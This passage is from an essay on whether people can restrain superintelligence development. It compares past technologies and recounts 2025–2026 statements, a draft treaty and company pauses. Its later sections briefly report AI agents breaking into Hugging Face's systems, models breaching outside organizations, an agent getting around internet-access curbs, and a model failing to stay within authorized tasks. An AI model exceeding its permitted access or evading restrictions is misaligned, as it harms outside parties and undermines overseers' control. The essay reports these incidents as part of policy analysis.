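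In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments that combined the genes of different species, and their colleagues complied. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules, under which most of the work resumed. Regulators approved human insulin made by this method in 1982. The biologists showed that researchers can stop voluntarily, but they stopped only for months and always intended to continue.

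Grace's *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022) lists many more technologies that people have avoided or greatly slowed despite their apparent value, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and the genetic enhancement of humans. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against group A strep, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. She notes that many countries have avoided human genetic modification without any explicit agreement, even though it might make them more competitive.

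A single country could probably cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. This form of geoengineering might cost a few billion dollars a year, yet no government has tried it on a large scale. Harvard researchers abandoned even a small outdoor experiment in 2024, after years of opposition.

Some of these decisions were probably mistakes, such as blocking a vaccine that could save hundreds of thousands of lives a year. But they are still evidence that people can hold back, because they show that people don't always build a valuable technology as soon as it becomes possible.

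### Which of these cases resemble AI?

Restraint seems to depend especially on how much someone gains by breaking it, whether others can see them break it, and whether breaking it requires something scarce.

| Technology | Gain from breaking restraint | Visibility to outsiders | Scarce inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Small and slow | Low | Human eggs |
| Biological weapons | Doubtful | Low | Few |
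| Nuclear weapons | Very large, but military | Fairly high | Enriched uranium or plutonium |
| Gene-splicing in 1974 | Large | Low | Few |
| Geoengineering | Uncertain, and shared with other countries | High | Few |
| Advanced AI | Very large, both commercial and military | High for now | Advanced chips and electricity |

Nuclear weapons are most like AI in that both are visible and depend on scarce inputs, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a treaty. But AI, unlike nuclear bombs, can be sold to ordinary customers. Companies expect enormous returns from it, and the chips that would train a superintelligence also run useful products, so a treaty couldn't simply ban the chips. Nuclear power has a similar problem, because a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. Inspectors have handled this with some success by measuring the material, but nobody has yet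 found an equally simple measurement that distinguishes a safe AI system from a dangerous one.

No case in the table combines a very large commercial gain with long and successful restraint. Of the other cases on Grace's list, nuclear power comes closest. American utilities started hardly any new reactors for about three decades after the late 1970s, despite the value of the electricity. Barnett and colleagues reply that coal and gas could generate electricity at a similar price, whereas nothing else could do what AI can. This is a good point about restraint in general, but ordinary AI might be a substitute for superintelligence. A government that banned only the most advanced systems would keep much of the economic benefit.

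The Mechanize essay gives three more examples of failed control. Catholic monarchies tried to censor printing, Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, and the United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. In all three cases the technology already existed and was easy to copy. Samuel Slater, who had worked in an English cotton mill, memorised its designs and took them to America in 1789. A trained AI model is also easy to copy, so a ban would probably fail once a superintelligence existed and its files had spread. But building one requires a huge data centre, which is much harder to move abroad than memorised designs.

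### What governments and companies did in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did Prince Harry, the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon and more than 100,000 others. The breadth of support suggests that choosing not to build superintelligence is politically possible, but the signatories couldn't impose a ban, and no major government has adopted one.

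MIRI followed in November with a detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which no country has signed. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a monitored facility, and members would also restrict research into more efficient training. The draft deals with most verification problems, but only by setting limits so strict that companies could no longer train anything like today's leading systems.

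In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, one of the few promises by a leading company to stop on its own. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. The race game predicts this, because a company that pauses alone gets the worst payoff.

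The first real pauses came that summer, after AI agents caused damage. In July, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, but began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. Anthropic's models had breached three outside organizations in badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

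These pauses slowed some work slightly. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, two weeks is about an eighth of the time one doubling takes. OpenAI also paused only part of its training.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

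Outside evaluators could provide some of the verification that an agreement would need. METR's study of Anthropic shows that a company can give evaluators access, but a rival wouldn't accept inspections in which the inspected company could redact so much of the evidence. Amodei's essay hasn't changed Anthropic's commercial plans much. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the company's later prospectus, those plans still depend on having AI improve AI.

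OpenAI stopped again in late September after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, as well as their use of tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that the company also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably kept to its authorized tasks in internal tests.

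That decision kept a finished system from reaching the public. But OpenAI had released the system's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by the end of November, so customers waited at most about two months. Rivals didn't wait for OpenAI, with Anthropic releasing Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Google announcing Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September.

Governments have promised less than the companies have. On 25 September, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. Neither country agreed to limit what it builds, but the channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, and regular talks could eventually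 lead to a treaty.

Four days later Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. On the day he signed it, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, and a few days earlier he had said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

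In the following weeks, the four biggest spenders on data centres kept to their investment plans for 2026, and METR's November results showed no slowdown in AI progress.
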